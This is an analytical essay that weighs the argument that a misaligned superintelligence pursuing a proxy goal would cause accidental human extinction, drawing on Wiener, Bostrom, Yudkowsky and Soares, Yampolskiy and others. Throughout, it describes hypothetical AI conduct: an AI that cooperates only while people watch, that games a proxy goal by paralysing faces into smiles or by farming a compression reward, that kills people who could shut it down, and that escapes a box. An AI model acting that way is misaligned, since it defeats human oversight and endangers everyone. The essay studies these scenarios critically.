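# Whether the unforeseeable methods of a misaligned superintelligence make accidental human extinction inevitable

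## The argument and the premises it needs

Proponents of the accidental-extinction argument hold that if people built a machine far more capable than themselves and gave it a slightly wrong goal, it would pursue that goal by methods no human would think of. They argue that nobody could therefore list the dangerous methods and forbid them beforehand, and that one of those methods would probably kill everyone, even if no human or machine wanted that result. The mathematician Norbert Wiener published an early version in 1960. The best-known recent version is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. The argument has several steps, and people who disagree about it are often disputing different ones.

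### A machine told to produce smiles

A superintelligence is an AI system more capable than humans across virtually all domains. *Friendly superintelligent AI* (Prinzing) follows the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Chalmers in requiring that it vastly outperform people in all, or nearly all, cognitive tasks. The definition concerns only performance, so such a system need not be conscious or have wants in the human sense. Yudkowsky and Soares say that machines "want" things, but *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) explains that they use the word as one might use it of a chess program that defends its pieces, lays traps and wins.

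Suppose the designers of a superintelligence want people to be happy. Happiness is hard to define and harder to measure, so they tell the AI to produce smiles. Producing smiles is a misspecified goal, or proxy goal, because it only approximates what the designers want.

The standard way to make such a goal precise is a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number so that an agent can prefer outcomes with higher numbers. Here the number might be the count of smiling faces. An action can lead to several outcomes, so the agent weights each outcome's number by its probability:

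EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

EU(a) is the expected utility of action *a*, U(o) is the utility of outcome *o*, and P(o | a) is the probability of *o* if the agent takes *a*. The sum runs over all outcomes. An expected-utility maximiser takes whichever action has the highest expected utility.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an AI's utility is the number of people smiling, and it picks the plan with the highest expected utility. Telling jokes has a 90 percent chance of making 3 billion people smile and otherwise achieves nothing, so its expected utility is 2.7 billion. Paralysing everyone's facial muscles into a grin has a 60 percent chance of making 8 billion people smile and otherwise achieves nothing, so its expected utility is 4.8 billion, and the AI chooses it. Now suppose people are watching closely and would probably intervene, which cuts the second plan's chance of success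 to 30 percent. Its expected utility drops to 2.4 billion, so the AI tells jokes instead, even though its goal hasn't changed. Bostrom (2012) warned in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent that cooperates because cooperation currently serves its goal will stop as soon as destruction would serve it better.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. It is his answer to the objection that a machine clever enough to paralyse eight billion faces would also see that doing so was stupid. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and a machine could have a great deal of that skill and use it to count grains of sand. He does not need to deny that there are moral facts, because even if such facts would move any fully rational being who grasped them, a machine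 might plan superbly and be unable to grasp them.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) report a reply by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who accept the orthogonality thesis for planning skill. They think, however, that a machine would threaten humanity only if it could also reflect on its own goals and revise them, and that this reflection would push it towards ethical coherence. Bales and colleagues are unconvinced, since plenty of people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without such self-examination. That seems right, but the thesis is modest. It concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and leaves open which goals engineers will produce.

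### The six premises

With those terms in hand, the argument goes as follows:

1. The AI's goal is somewhat wrong.
2. The AI optimises that goal hard.
3. Nobody can foresee the methods it will use.
4. So nobody can list the harms and forbid them in advance.
5. Some method it uses destroys what humans need to live.
6. Nobody can stop it in time.

Premises 5 and 6 are enough for extinction by themselves. The first four are there to make those two believable.

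A wrong goal can arise in at least two ways, according to Bales and colleagues. Designers may reward the wrong thing, for example by rewarding smiles because they cannot measure happiness. Or they may reward the right thing and still get the wrong goal, because training covers only a limited range of situations. An AI trained among people who smiled only when they were happy could end up pursuing either smiles or happiness, and its designers would see no difference until it had the power to produce one without the other. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured survival and reproduction but produced creatures that crave ice cream. Kraus objects that evolution had no engineer pausing it to run tests and make changes.

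Premise 2 is about the difference between finding a good option and searching for the best one. Modest goals do not obviously help. Bostrom considers an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can always use more resources to check the count again, and if checking has no downside for it, it may never stop. It is disputable whether advanced AI would work like this. A common argument is that an agent is open to manipulation unless it behaves as an expected-utility maximiser, and that a sufficiently advanced AI would not leave itself open in this way. Bales and colleagues note that Elliott Thornley and Bales himself have challenged the link between avoiding manipulation and maximising expected utility, and that Eric Drexler thinks people can build advanced AI that has no goals in the relevant sense.

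Premise 3 starts from the fact that people asked how to make someone smile think of jokes. John Danaher, summarising Bostrom's later work for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, attributes this to innate and learned biases and filters, which a superintelligence might not share. Its best plan could therefore be an unforeseen maximum, an option that scores higher on the stated goal than anything the designers considered but that they would not want. Even so, people can be confident of the result a more capable agent will reach while being unsure which actions it will take, which researchers call Vingean uncertainty.

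The step from there to premise 4 works against one kind of safeguard, a list of forbidden methods. A designer who forbids facial paralysis has not forbidden electrodes in the brain, or whatever method comes after that. But engineers seldom make things safe by listing every way they could fail. Yudkowsky (2006) gives the example of civil engineers, who cannot say whether an arbitrary structure would carry 30-ton vehicles but can pick a design that they know will, and add a safety margin. He worried that AI researchers would assemble working algorithms without understanding the whole well enough to do the same.

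The widest gap in the argument lies between premise 4, which is about what people know, and premise 5, which is about what the AI does. A plan is not lethal just because people can't foresee it, and if the methods were unforeseeable in every respect, nobody could foresee that they would be deadly. In the smile example, an AI whose goal counts human smiles has a reason to keep human faces in existence. People with permanently frozen grins are in a dreadful condition, but they are alive, as are the people in Prinzing's example, where an AI told to maximise happiness uses brain electrodes to keep everyone in a vacuous euphoria.

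A proponent needs a further premise to get from a wrong goal to extinction. It might be that things other than living people can satisfy the goal, or that the AI needs so much matter and energy that it leaves none for anyone else. The usual premise is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Bostrom thinks people can predict that a superintelligence would pursue these means, but he says explicitly that they cannot predict its specific actions.

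Against premise 6, Kraus points out that intelligence is not the same as power. Laboratories could tighten their security, cheap AI monitors could read a suspect system's outputs and emails, and an AI trying to seize power might face billions of other capable AI agents. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents on humanity's side either. Doubts about premise 6 also extend to premise 5, because in the worked example above, watchful humans changed which plan the AI chose without changing its goal.

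### From Wiener to Yudkowsky and Soares

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) already contained much of this argument. Wiener discussed checkers programs that, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the person who had programmed them, using tactics that person might not have foreseen. He rejected the view that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in. He also warned that people might in principle be able to understand everything a machine does, but only long after it has finished. His examples include the sorcerer's apprentice, nearly drowned by a broom that will not stop fetching water, and a bottle factory that bankrupts its owner by maximising production. The grimmest is a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win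 under those rules in a way that destroys the country. Wiener therefore advised anyone starting a machine too fast to interrupt to check first that its goal is what people actually want, and not just a "colorful imitation" of it.

Wiener had premises 1, 3 and 6, but he treated disaster as a danger to guard against and did not claim that it would follow. The next addition to the argument was a reason to expect the gap in ability to become enormous. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, credit the statistician I. J. Good with proposing in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter and would then leave human intelligence far behind. The writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge took up the idea in 1993. He held that a future with smarter-than-human minds differs in kind from one with only better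 gadgets.

The smiles come from an argument between Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. In 2001 Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and body language, and basing the values of more intelligent machines on that recognition. In the chapter he drafted in 2006 and published in 2008, Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine, given enough power, would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this drama. He said Yudkowsky was assuming an AI intelligent enough to control a galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley-face from a human face.

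Hibbard's objection to the wording is fair, but it confuses the AI's abilities with those of the older, cruder recogniser that defines its goal. The AI could tell a drawing from a human face and still pursue whatever the recogniser counts as a smile. Hibbard did add that even simple networks can learn to make this distinction. But even if the designers trained the recogniser to make it, a human face paralysed in a smile would still count.

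Bostrom took the example to roughly that point in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He called the problem "perverse instantiation", which Prinzing describes as following the letter of the instructions while betraying their spirit. Katja Grace argues in *Superintelligence 12* (2014), her notes for a reading group on the book, that a smart machine would know what its designers meant but its goal would still be smiles. Bostrom used a separate term, "infrastructure profusion", for cases in which an AI turns most available resources into infrastructure for its goal at humanity's expense. The argument for extinction depends more on this second failure.

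The notes also include a dissent by the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks that people who fear a takeover are projecting a domineering male psychology onto machines. Yet Pinker accepts something very like orthogonality, since he says that being smart is not the same as wanting something. He and Bostrom disagree about whether a machine with no urge to dominate would still take resources as a means to whatever goals it has.

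By 2025 the explanation of how an AI acquires a wrong goal had changed. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares mostly leave out the programmer who writes a bad instruction. They say that companies "grow" AI systems through training rather than craft them, and that nobody can tell from a system's billions of learned numbers what it will pursue.

### Accident and intent

In every version of the story, extinction is an accident from the designers' point of view. Yudkowsky writes that few people would deliberately choose to destroy the world, so he finds the prospect of its destruction by mistake very worrying. Whether the machine intends extinction varies from case to case, and a useful test is to ask what would happen to its plan if some people survived.

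Suppose an AI covers the continents with factories for molecular smiley-faces, and their waste heat ends agriculture. Human extinction would then be a side effect, because the AI's plan would lose nothing if a few thousand people survived in a shelter, and it would have no reason to look for them. If the AI instead killed people because they might switch it off, any survivors would be a flaw in its plan, and it would look for them. That killing would be deliberate, even though the AI would bear no grudge and would value the deaths only as a means.

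In between are people who are in the way. They live on land the AI could use for factories, or their bodies contain useful matter. Caplan (2016) reproduces a list of claims in which Yudkowsky describes this case: an AI that makes paperclips does not hate anyone, but people consist of atoms it could turn into paperclips, so leaving them alive would mean fewer paperclips. The AI gains nothing from their deaths as such. If they left the site, it could let them go, at least until it wanted more land. These deaths can reasonably be counted as accidents because the AI has no aim that concerns human deaths, though a court would probably call them intentional. Bostrom allows for both motives in a footnote, saying that humans might be threats and certainly are physical resources.

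A proponent has to show more to establish accidental extinction than deliberate extinction. An AI trying to kill everyone would go after survivors, but a side effect would have to reach every person without being aimed at them, which is physically much harder. Yudkowsky and Soares do not rest their case on side effects alone, since the AI in their book's fictional scenario starts a pandemic.

### Possible, likely or inevitable

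Defenders of the argument may mean that nobody can rule out extinction, that extinction is the likely default if someone builds a superintelligence, or that extinction is inevitable. All three conclusions use the same premises, but the stronger conclusions need much stronger versions of them.

| Premise | Nobody can rule extinction out | Extinction is the likely default | Extinction is inevitable |
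|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wrong goal | It might happen | It happens in most projects | It happens in every project |
| 2. Hard optimisation | Some system might do it | Usual ways of building AI lead to it | No design avoids it |
| 3 and 4. Methods nobody can foresee or list | People might miss a lethal method | People usually miss the ones that matter, and other safeguards usually fail too | No list or other safeguard ever suffices |
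| 5. Lethal method | Some high-scoring plan might be lethal | The plan the AI picks is usually lethal | The plan it picks is lethal for every wrong goal |
| 6. No stopping it | Human resistance might fail | It usually fails | It always fails |

Ignorance of what a superintelligence would do is nearly enough to support the weakest conclusion, that nobody can promise people would survive it. The burden of proof then falls on whoever claims that one of the premises is false. The same ignorance gives no support to the strongest conclusion, that extinction is inevitable, because a single workable design, or a single wrong goal whose best plan leaves people alive, would refute it.

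The middle conclusion needs probabilities. The chance of extinction by this route is the chance that a system has a wrong goal, times the chance that it optimises hard for that goal, times the chance that its plan is lethal, times the chance that nobody stops it, with each chance conditional on the earlier steps. Premises 3 and 4 are reasons to set the last two probabilities high. If each of the four is 90 percent, the product is about 66 percent. At 80 percent each, it is about 41 percent. These estimates need care because splitting the argument into more steps can lower the result, and because they cover only one system. If each new superintelligence carried an independent 10 percent chance of killing everyone, twenty of them would bring the total to about 88 percent.

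Published opinion varies widely. Bales and colleagues advise readers to take the arguments as "aiming at plausibility rather than very high probability or proof". They cite two philosophers, Joseph Carlsmith, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10 percent, and David Thorstad, who doubts that the risk is that high. Kraus recalls Yudkowsky telling the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. For the four steps above to yield that figure, their probabilities would have to average about 99.9 percent, before allowing for the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence in Roose's lifetime.

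Yudkowsky and Soares say their book's title is not a claim of inevitability, although it sounds like one. In the book's online supplement, under the question *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they write that they did not intend the title to convey "complete certitude". They compare it to shouting to a friend who lifts a vial of poison that they'll die if they drink it, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend, who might then live on paralysed from the neck down. They still think it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. The outcome they describe as most likely is that AI consumes the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end and wipes out humanity in the process.

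Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, as Kraus quotes it, is also conditional on someone building a superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques and current understanding. Like the person shouting about the poison, who assumes the friend can still put the vial down, Yudkowsky and Soares assume the danger can still be avoided, and they ask for an international treaty to shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence.

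## What can be predicted about an agent more capable than its designers

Under premise 3, nobody can foresee the methods a superintelligence would use. This idea comes partly from fiction writing. Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. Vinge came to think that writers face this problem whenever they imagine a mind greater than their own. But proponents of the accidental-extinction argument have to be confident of the outcome even though they can't foresee what the machine will do.

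### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Anyone who could predict its every move could have played as well as it did by making the moves they predicted. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't have predicted every move. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference work Arbital, states the general rule that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play.

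A commenter on the entry points out that Deep Blue was a program, so a person with enough time could work through its calculations by hand and predict every move. The principle therefore has to be limited to predictions that people make before the move and without a machine's help. Running a copy of an agent beforehand wouldn't be enough to predict its actions in the world, because the copy would also need a copy of its surroundings, including the people it was going to deal with.

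Many of Deep Blue's chess moves remain easy to guess. If an opponent captures its queen and Deep Blue can capture back, a beginner will probably expect it to. An amateur might correctly guess nine of every ten moves and still lose because of the one they missed.

Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, as White does at the start of a game, and an observer who can't tell good moves from bad gives each a 5 percent chance. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using the observer's probabilities. The observer has the same beliefs about both players' next moves, but would bet on Deep Blue to beat a strong human and on RandomBlue to lose to almost anybody.

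The 5 percent figures don't reflect how a move's quality affects whether it is played. The observer doesn't know which of the 20 moves is best but expects Deep Blue to play it or one nearly as good. RandomBlue will play the best move one time in 20. If a game depended on finding the best of 20 moves ten times in a row, RandomBlue's chance would be about one in 10 trillion (0.05^10).

| What the observer believes | Deep Blue | RandomBlue |
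|---|---|---|
| Chance that it plays any particular move | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that it plays the best move, whichever that is | High | 5% |
| Likely explanation of a move that looks bad | The move is better than it looks | The lottery picked a bad move |
| Likely result against a strong human | Win | Loss |

This is the simplest form of Vingean uncertainty. It exists only because the observer can't think everything through. In their online answer to *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that the rules of chess determine every consequence of every move, but no player can work them all out, not even Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. A surprising move from a stronger player is therefore evidence about chess as well as the player.

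A chess player's odds of winning can be estimated quite precisely without predicting any moves. In the Elo rating system, every 400 points of difference multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten. *Generalisation isn't actually that important* gives Stockfish a rating of 3700 and the human record as 2882. The 818-point gap implies odds of roughly 110 to 1 against the best human player in history. But this estimate depends on a record of past games, and there are none between humanity and a superintelligence.

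Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) explains how someone can predict an agent's results without predicting its actions. In his example, a friend is driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict which way the car will turn at any junction, but he expects to arrive because he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there and knows the city. One commenter found this unremarkable, since a thermostat's owner can predict the room's temperature without predicting when the heating will come on. A reader of the essay's 2012 rerun objected that we can also predict that about half of many coin tosses will be heads, which involves no intelligence. But the coin forecast follows from the odds on each toss, while the odds on each of Deep Blue's moves aren't enough to predict its results. Someone who knew only those odds would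 instead predict the results of RandomBlue, a player that chooses its moves at random with the same odds.

### Yampolskiy's proof and its limits

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned Vinge's principle into a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence.
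3. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.
4. So no person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.

If step 1 covers all of a superintelligence's decisions, step 2 is plausible, at least for someone who can't work through the machine's code by hand. But then the proof establishes only that a person will get some decisions wrong. If step 1 covers just a few decisions, step 2 fails, because a person can correctly predict that a superintelligence would get an easy sum right without being its equal. Yampolskiy denies that people can predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", but accepts that they can do better than random guessing.

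The proof also doesn't stop people from proving limits on the outcome. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a position in which White has extra pieces that can't accomplish anything. Black can move the king back and forth for the rest of the game, and a human sees immediately that this is a draw. Stockfish rates White as clearly winning until its search reaches the point where the 50-move rule ends the game. A human who can't predict where Stockfish will put its rooks can still predict the draw, because no rook move changes the result.

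Physical laws can set the same kind of limit. Yampolskiy reports the argument that people know enough chemistry to be sure no agent, however clever, could turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemical reagents. He also quotes Michael Nielsen, who suggests using the laws of physics to exclude some futures even after AI becomes dominant. These limits are very loose because plenty of lethal plans break no physical law. Tighter limits would probably have to come from the machine's design.

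The proof also doesn't cover checking a plan. A person who couldn't have predicted a plan, because they couldn't have come up with it, may still be able to judge it once the machine presents it. Many people can follow a mathematical proof line by line that they could never have found. Plans for the real world are harder to judge. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of showing 11th-century people a sketch of an air conditioner. They could have understood cooling a house with river water, but they lacked the physics to see why the sketch would work. They could still have refused to build anything they didn't understand, which would have left their houses hot but prevented any harm from the air conditioner. The same policy would protect people from a superintelligence that waited for their approval and described its plans honestly, but a misaligned one might do neither.

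Other researchers have looked for a firmer impossibility result in the theory of computation. In 2021, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues published a theorem that no single algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program is safe. For example, an AI might run another program and begin harming people if that program ever finishes. Deciding whether the AI is safe would require knowing whether the other program finishes, and no general method can determine that for all programs. In an essay for the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the same reasoning rules out a general test for whether a program behaves like a calculator. People can still make reliable calculators because they only have to verify the ones they make.

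The two then make a stronger argument, that no simple algorithm could guarantee the safety of even one particular superintelligence. They assume that no intelligent system can know for certain what it will decide before it deliberates. If a simple safety algorithm existed, the AI could run it on itself and learn the answer early, which contradicts the assumption. They concede that the argument doesn't rule out probabilistic predictions, since people are often fairly sure what they will decide. One of them, for example, can be confident without much thought of not having ice cream for dinner.

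Even with that concession, the argument seems to prove less than they want. Someone choosing from a menu can be almost completely certain that they won't murder the waiter and still have to decide what to eat. A safety algorithm would similarly let the AI know something it will not do, while leaving it everything else to deliberate about. Their better point is about the burden of proof. When everyone's life is at stake, they want a probability of safety to come with a proven margin of error, and they know of no method that supplies one for the kinds of system likely to reach general intelligence.

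Yampolskiy concludes that "100% safe AI" is impossible and that "Safer AI" is still worth pursuing. But a year later, in *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that the problem of controlling a superintelligence has no solution, and that partial safety isn't good enough where humanity's existence is concerned. That standard can be right even if extinction is unlikely. Building a machine with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone would be reckless, even though people would probably survive. Yampolskiy also quotes Yudkowsky, himself a pessimist about AI, warning people not to declare safe AI impossible before they have studied the problem in detail.

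### Options that nobody has thought of

Chess is a poor model for premise 4, the claim that nobody can list the harmful methods and forbid them in advance. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict which move it would choose, but they could list every move open to it and could have blocked any of them. A proponent of premise 4 needs to show cognitive uncontainability, which means that people cannot conceive of all the strategies open to the agent. In its strong form, as in the air conditioner example, the agent uses facts people don't know, so they wouldn't recognise a winning strategy even if they saw it.

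Neither kind of ignorance arises in a domain that is small enough and properly closed. Arbital's example is tic-tac-toe, which people can learn to play well enough to draw against even a flawless opponent. Yampolskiy accepts that people can verify the source code of a simple tic-tac-toe program and control it completely.

Arbital adds the caveat that any such program runs on a computer, which is part of the world. An agent that could use its transistors as a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent would have far more options than the nine squares. An ordinary tic-tac-toe program lacks these options because it considers only the squares. Whether a domain is closed therefore depends partly on what the agent can consider, and a superintelligence could by definition consider a great deal.

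Believers in strong uncontainability also point to rich domains like human psychology, where the tricks people have discovered often seemed very surprising. They appeal to history too, since nobody in the 10th century could have anticipated the methods of the 20th. But people in both centuries had the same kind of brain, and the new methods came from a thousand years of accumulated experiments, tools and institutions. The comparison is therefore good evidence that powerful undiscovered methods exist, but weaker evidence that a machine could find them mainly by thinking, before anyone noticed it running the experiments.

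An agent that is less competent than humans overall can still surprise them with strange strategies, because it searches parts of a rich domain that humans find hard to search. Unforeseen methods are therefore a problem well before superintelligence, and a surprising strategy is not in itself a sign that the machine would win a conflict with humanity.

### Hard calls and easy calls

Under the heading "Hard Calls and Easy Calls" in *Resources for Introduction*, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish forecasts of a particular path, which are hard, from forecasts of where a great many paths end up, which are easy. In *Resources for Part II*, they apply this distinction to the extinction scenario in their book, which they say is not a prediction. Each step may be plausible, but the chance of the whole sequence shrinks quickly. If ten steps each have an 80 percent chance, the chance that all of them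 happen is only 11 percent. They are much more confident of the ending because they think most other paths also lead to it.

It is consistent to predict an outcome without being able to predict the methods. An observer of Deep Blue can be sure of the result without knowing the moves, but that observer knows what Deep Blue is trying to do. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that he could predict the outcome of Kasparov's games because he understood Kasparov's goals. A misaligned AI's goal is, by premise 1, something other than what its designers wanted, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody can read it off the trained system. They write that smarter AIs will more predictably reach "whatever destination they were steering toward", but that doesn't help much in predicting the outcome if the destination is unknown.

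Suppose a stranger, rather than his friend, picks Yudkowsky up. The stranger is an excellent driver, but nobody else knows his destination. Yudkowsky can predict that the stranger will reach it. He can also predict that he will miss his own flight, since few of the places the stranger might be going are the airport. But he can't conclude that he will die unless most of the possible journeys involve killing the passenger.

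The same point can be put as a sum over the goals *g* that the AI might have:

P(extinction) = Σ P(g) × P(extinction | the AI pursues g)

The more confident we are in an AI's ability, the more we should expect it to achieve its goal. But its ability doesn't determine how many of the possible goals would lead to everyone's death. In chess, the rules make one player's win the other's loss. No such rule makes an AI's success incompatible with human survival, although the two could certainly conflict.

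Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that anyone could avoid the problem by finding out the AI's goal first. If a goal is just a summary of behaviour, in the way that rabbits desire carrots if they tend to eat them, nobody can know whether an AI wants to hurt people without already knowing whether it tends to hurt them. If the AI learns its goal in training, the designers may misread what it has learned, for example by mistaking a goal of smiles for a goal of happiness. Wiring in a goal directly would solve the problem, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this a "technological fantasy" for the systems most likely to become generally intelligent.

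They conclude that any estimate of the probability of doom is dubious and decline to give one, but they think their argument is a reason to consider catastrophe more likely. These positions are compatible if the second is only a comparison. Someone who had been relying on alignment research should become more worried than before, but the argument doesn't provide a starting probability.

Proponents of the easy call reply that agents with very different goals need many of the same things to achieve them. If explorers found an alien machine full of superconducting cables, they could guess that it moved electrical power efficiently without knowing what the power was for. Yampolskiy quotes Bostrom's prediction that a superintelligence would spread through space in a sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If nearly every goal leads to such expansion, people can know enough about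 the outcome without knowing the goal. The easy call therefore depends on instrumental convergence and can be no more certain than that claim.

Vinge's principle by itself gives no reason to expect a bad outcome. In the same passage, Bostrom suggests that people might predict what follows the creation of a superintelligence from its builders' values, since the builders could influence what it wants. A superintelligence that wanted people to flourish would also use methods nobody could foresee, and people who knew its goal could be just as confident of the result.

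### What no intelligence can predict

Some processes are so sensitive to tiny disturbances that no agent could predict them for long, however intelligent it was. This complicates the assumption, made so far in this discussion, that a sufficiently capable agent achieves its goals. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) analyses a ball that bounces without friction among three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm and is at least L = 5 cm from its neighbours. The analysis compares two possible paths for the ball that start out parallel, a tiny distance d₀ apart.

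If the ball strikes a disk at an angle θ from head-on, it is travelling along a line that passes R sin θ from the disk's centre. A small gap d₀ between the two paths therefore changes the angle by d₀ / (R cos θ). Reflection doubles this difference, and by the time the ball has crossed to the next disk the gap has grown to at least 2L × d₀ / (R cos θ). Since cos θ is never greater than 1:

d₁ ≥ (2L / R) × d₀ = 5 × d₀

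The gap grows at least fivefold with every bounce. An atom is about 10⁻¹⁰ metres wide, so twelve bounces enlarge a gap of that width to at least 2.4 cm. This is more than a disk's radius, so one path could hit the next disk in the centre while the other missed it. Measuring the starting position a million times more precisely would extend the prediction by fewer than nine bounces, and Heninger argues that quantum uncertainty rules out even that improvement once the precision reaches the width of an atom.

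Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use the weather as an example of how chaos limits prediction, since detailed simulations do worse than historical averages after about ten days. They also think that chaos in the brain probably makes some human behaviour unpredictable in principle, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to gain precise, long-term control over a person. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies this to scenarios such as one in which a boxed AI makes a remark that slightly changes the listener's tone of voice with the next person they meet, starting a long chain of consequences that ends in nanofactories that can kill everyone. It argues that no intelligence could plan such a chain, because it would pass through something chaotic.

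It is hard to draw larger conclusions from pinball because people are good at it. Heninger notes that experts catch the ball on the flippers and aim it at ramps, keeping it away from the chaotic parts of the table. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *You can't predict a game of pinball* took this as a refutation. One of them pointed out that control can replace prediction, since fast feedback can hold a fusion plasma steady even though the plasma is extremely chaotic. The same commenter added that anyone who cared only about the score could reprogram the machine. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* also objects that if chaos prevented planning, it would prevent humans from planning too. To defend the argument, someone would have to show that people have already found nearly all the exploitable regularity.

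AI Impacts concedes that engineers can sometimes remove the chaos from a system or make it irrelevant, and that people might be controllable even if nobody can predict them. It also discusses a proposal by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who think that humans with the help of narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence over long time horizons. AI Impacts finds this unlikely, because people are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable.

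Chaos is therefore weak evidence that humanity would win, since it handicaps both sides. It does affect which plans could work. An agent that can't predict a system has to keep watching it and correcting course, as people would have to adjust their efforts daily to steer the weather. That requires continuing access to the world and gives people more chances to notice and intervene than a plan that needs only a single well-chosen remark. This is somewhat reassuring if the AI has little access to the outside world, but much less so if it already runs factories.

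Chaos makes accidental harm more likely, because an agent corrects only what it tracks. An AI that wanted smiles would monitor faces and the machinery that produced smiles. If that machinery disturbed rainfall or a food web, the AI might be unable to predict the consequences and have no reason to find out. An AI with a good goal would face the same limits on prediction, but it would have a reason to leave such systems alone or watch them closely.

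Chaos probably adds much more to the risk of an unforeseen disaster than to the risk that such a disaster leaves no survivors. Heninger and Johnson explain that the long-run statistics of relatively simple chaotic systems are often predictable even when the details aren't. The exceptions include systems that can settle into quite different patterns of behaviour. Pushing one of these into a new pattern could do enormous damage that neither humans nor the AI had foreseen. But to cause extinction, that damage would have to kill everyone even though neither humans nor the AI were directing it.

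AI Impacts also describes an effect that involves no mistake on the agent's part. Any planner benefits from a more predictable world, so it has a reason to remove chaos. AI Impacts compares this with James C. Scott's observation that planned forests, farms and cities tend to be less complex than unplanned ones. A superintelligence with a wrong goal might simplify the ecosystems people depend on for the same reason, or restrict people themselves, since they are among the harder things to predict.

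## Why the highest-scoring plan may be one the designer never considered

An agent can find a plan that its designers missed by searching more plans than they did, even if it is not much cleverer than they are. Thought experiments about this difference in the number of plans searched are the main support for premise 4, that no list of forbidden methods would be complete.

### Two sets of plans

Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* breaks the mistake into steps. A designer has a standard of goodness, V, that is too complicated to write down, so she looks for a simpler goal, U, to give the AI.

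1. She thinks of a set of plans and works out that plan A scores highest on U.
2. Plan A is also good by her own standard V, so she concludes that an AI pursuing U would do good.
3. The AI searches a larger set, which contains all her plans and also plan B.
4. Plan B scores higher than A on U and far lower on V, and the AI chooses it.

In symbols, E[U | B] > E[U | A], while E[V | B] is far below E[V | A]. Here E[U | A] is the expected score on U if the AI carries out plan A, and the other terms are defined the same way.

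The designer may have correctly judged every plan she considered, but she mistook the best plan she could think of for the best plan available. Arbital suggests that people are prone to this mistake because they look for plans they would like.

### Schmidhuber's reward for compression

The standard example comes from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. His paper *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) proposed that an agent should store everything it observes, keep looking for shorter ways to encode that record, and receive an internal reward in proportion to the bits it saves. Newton's law of gravity, for example, is a short formula that greatly shortens the description of many falling apples. An agent with this reward would have a reason to do science, and Schmidhuber thought the same drive explained art, music and jokes.

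He had already considered two ways for an agent to waste its time. If it sits in a dark room, its observations soon become completely predictable. If it stares at white noise, it sees data it can never compress. It gets no reward in either case, because its compression doesn't improve.

According to Arbital, Yudkowsky pointed out another option during the questions after the talk. The AI could build a device that encrypts a very regular string of ones and zeros, record the output, and then have the device reveal the key. The output looks like white noise until the key is revealed, and then becomes as predictable as the dark room. Neither state earns a reward by itself, but moving from one to the other earns an enormous one, and the AI could repeat this forever without learning anything about the world.

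Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, gives the arithmetic for a very similar objection and credits it to Steve Rayhawk. A program generates 2ⁿ random-looking bits from a secret seed *n* bits long. If *n* is 30, the agent has to store about 1.07 billion bits until it learns the seed. It can then replace them with the 30-bit seed and a short program, and each extra bit of seed doubles the reward for doing so.

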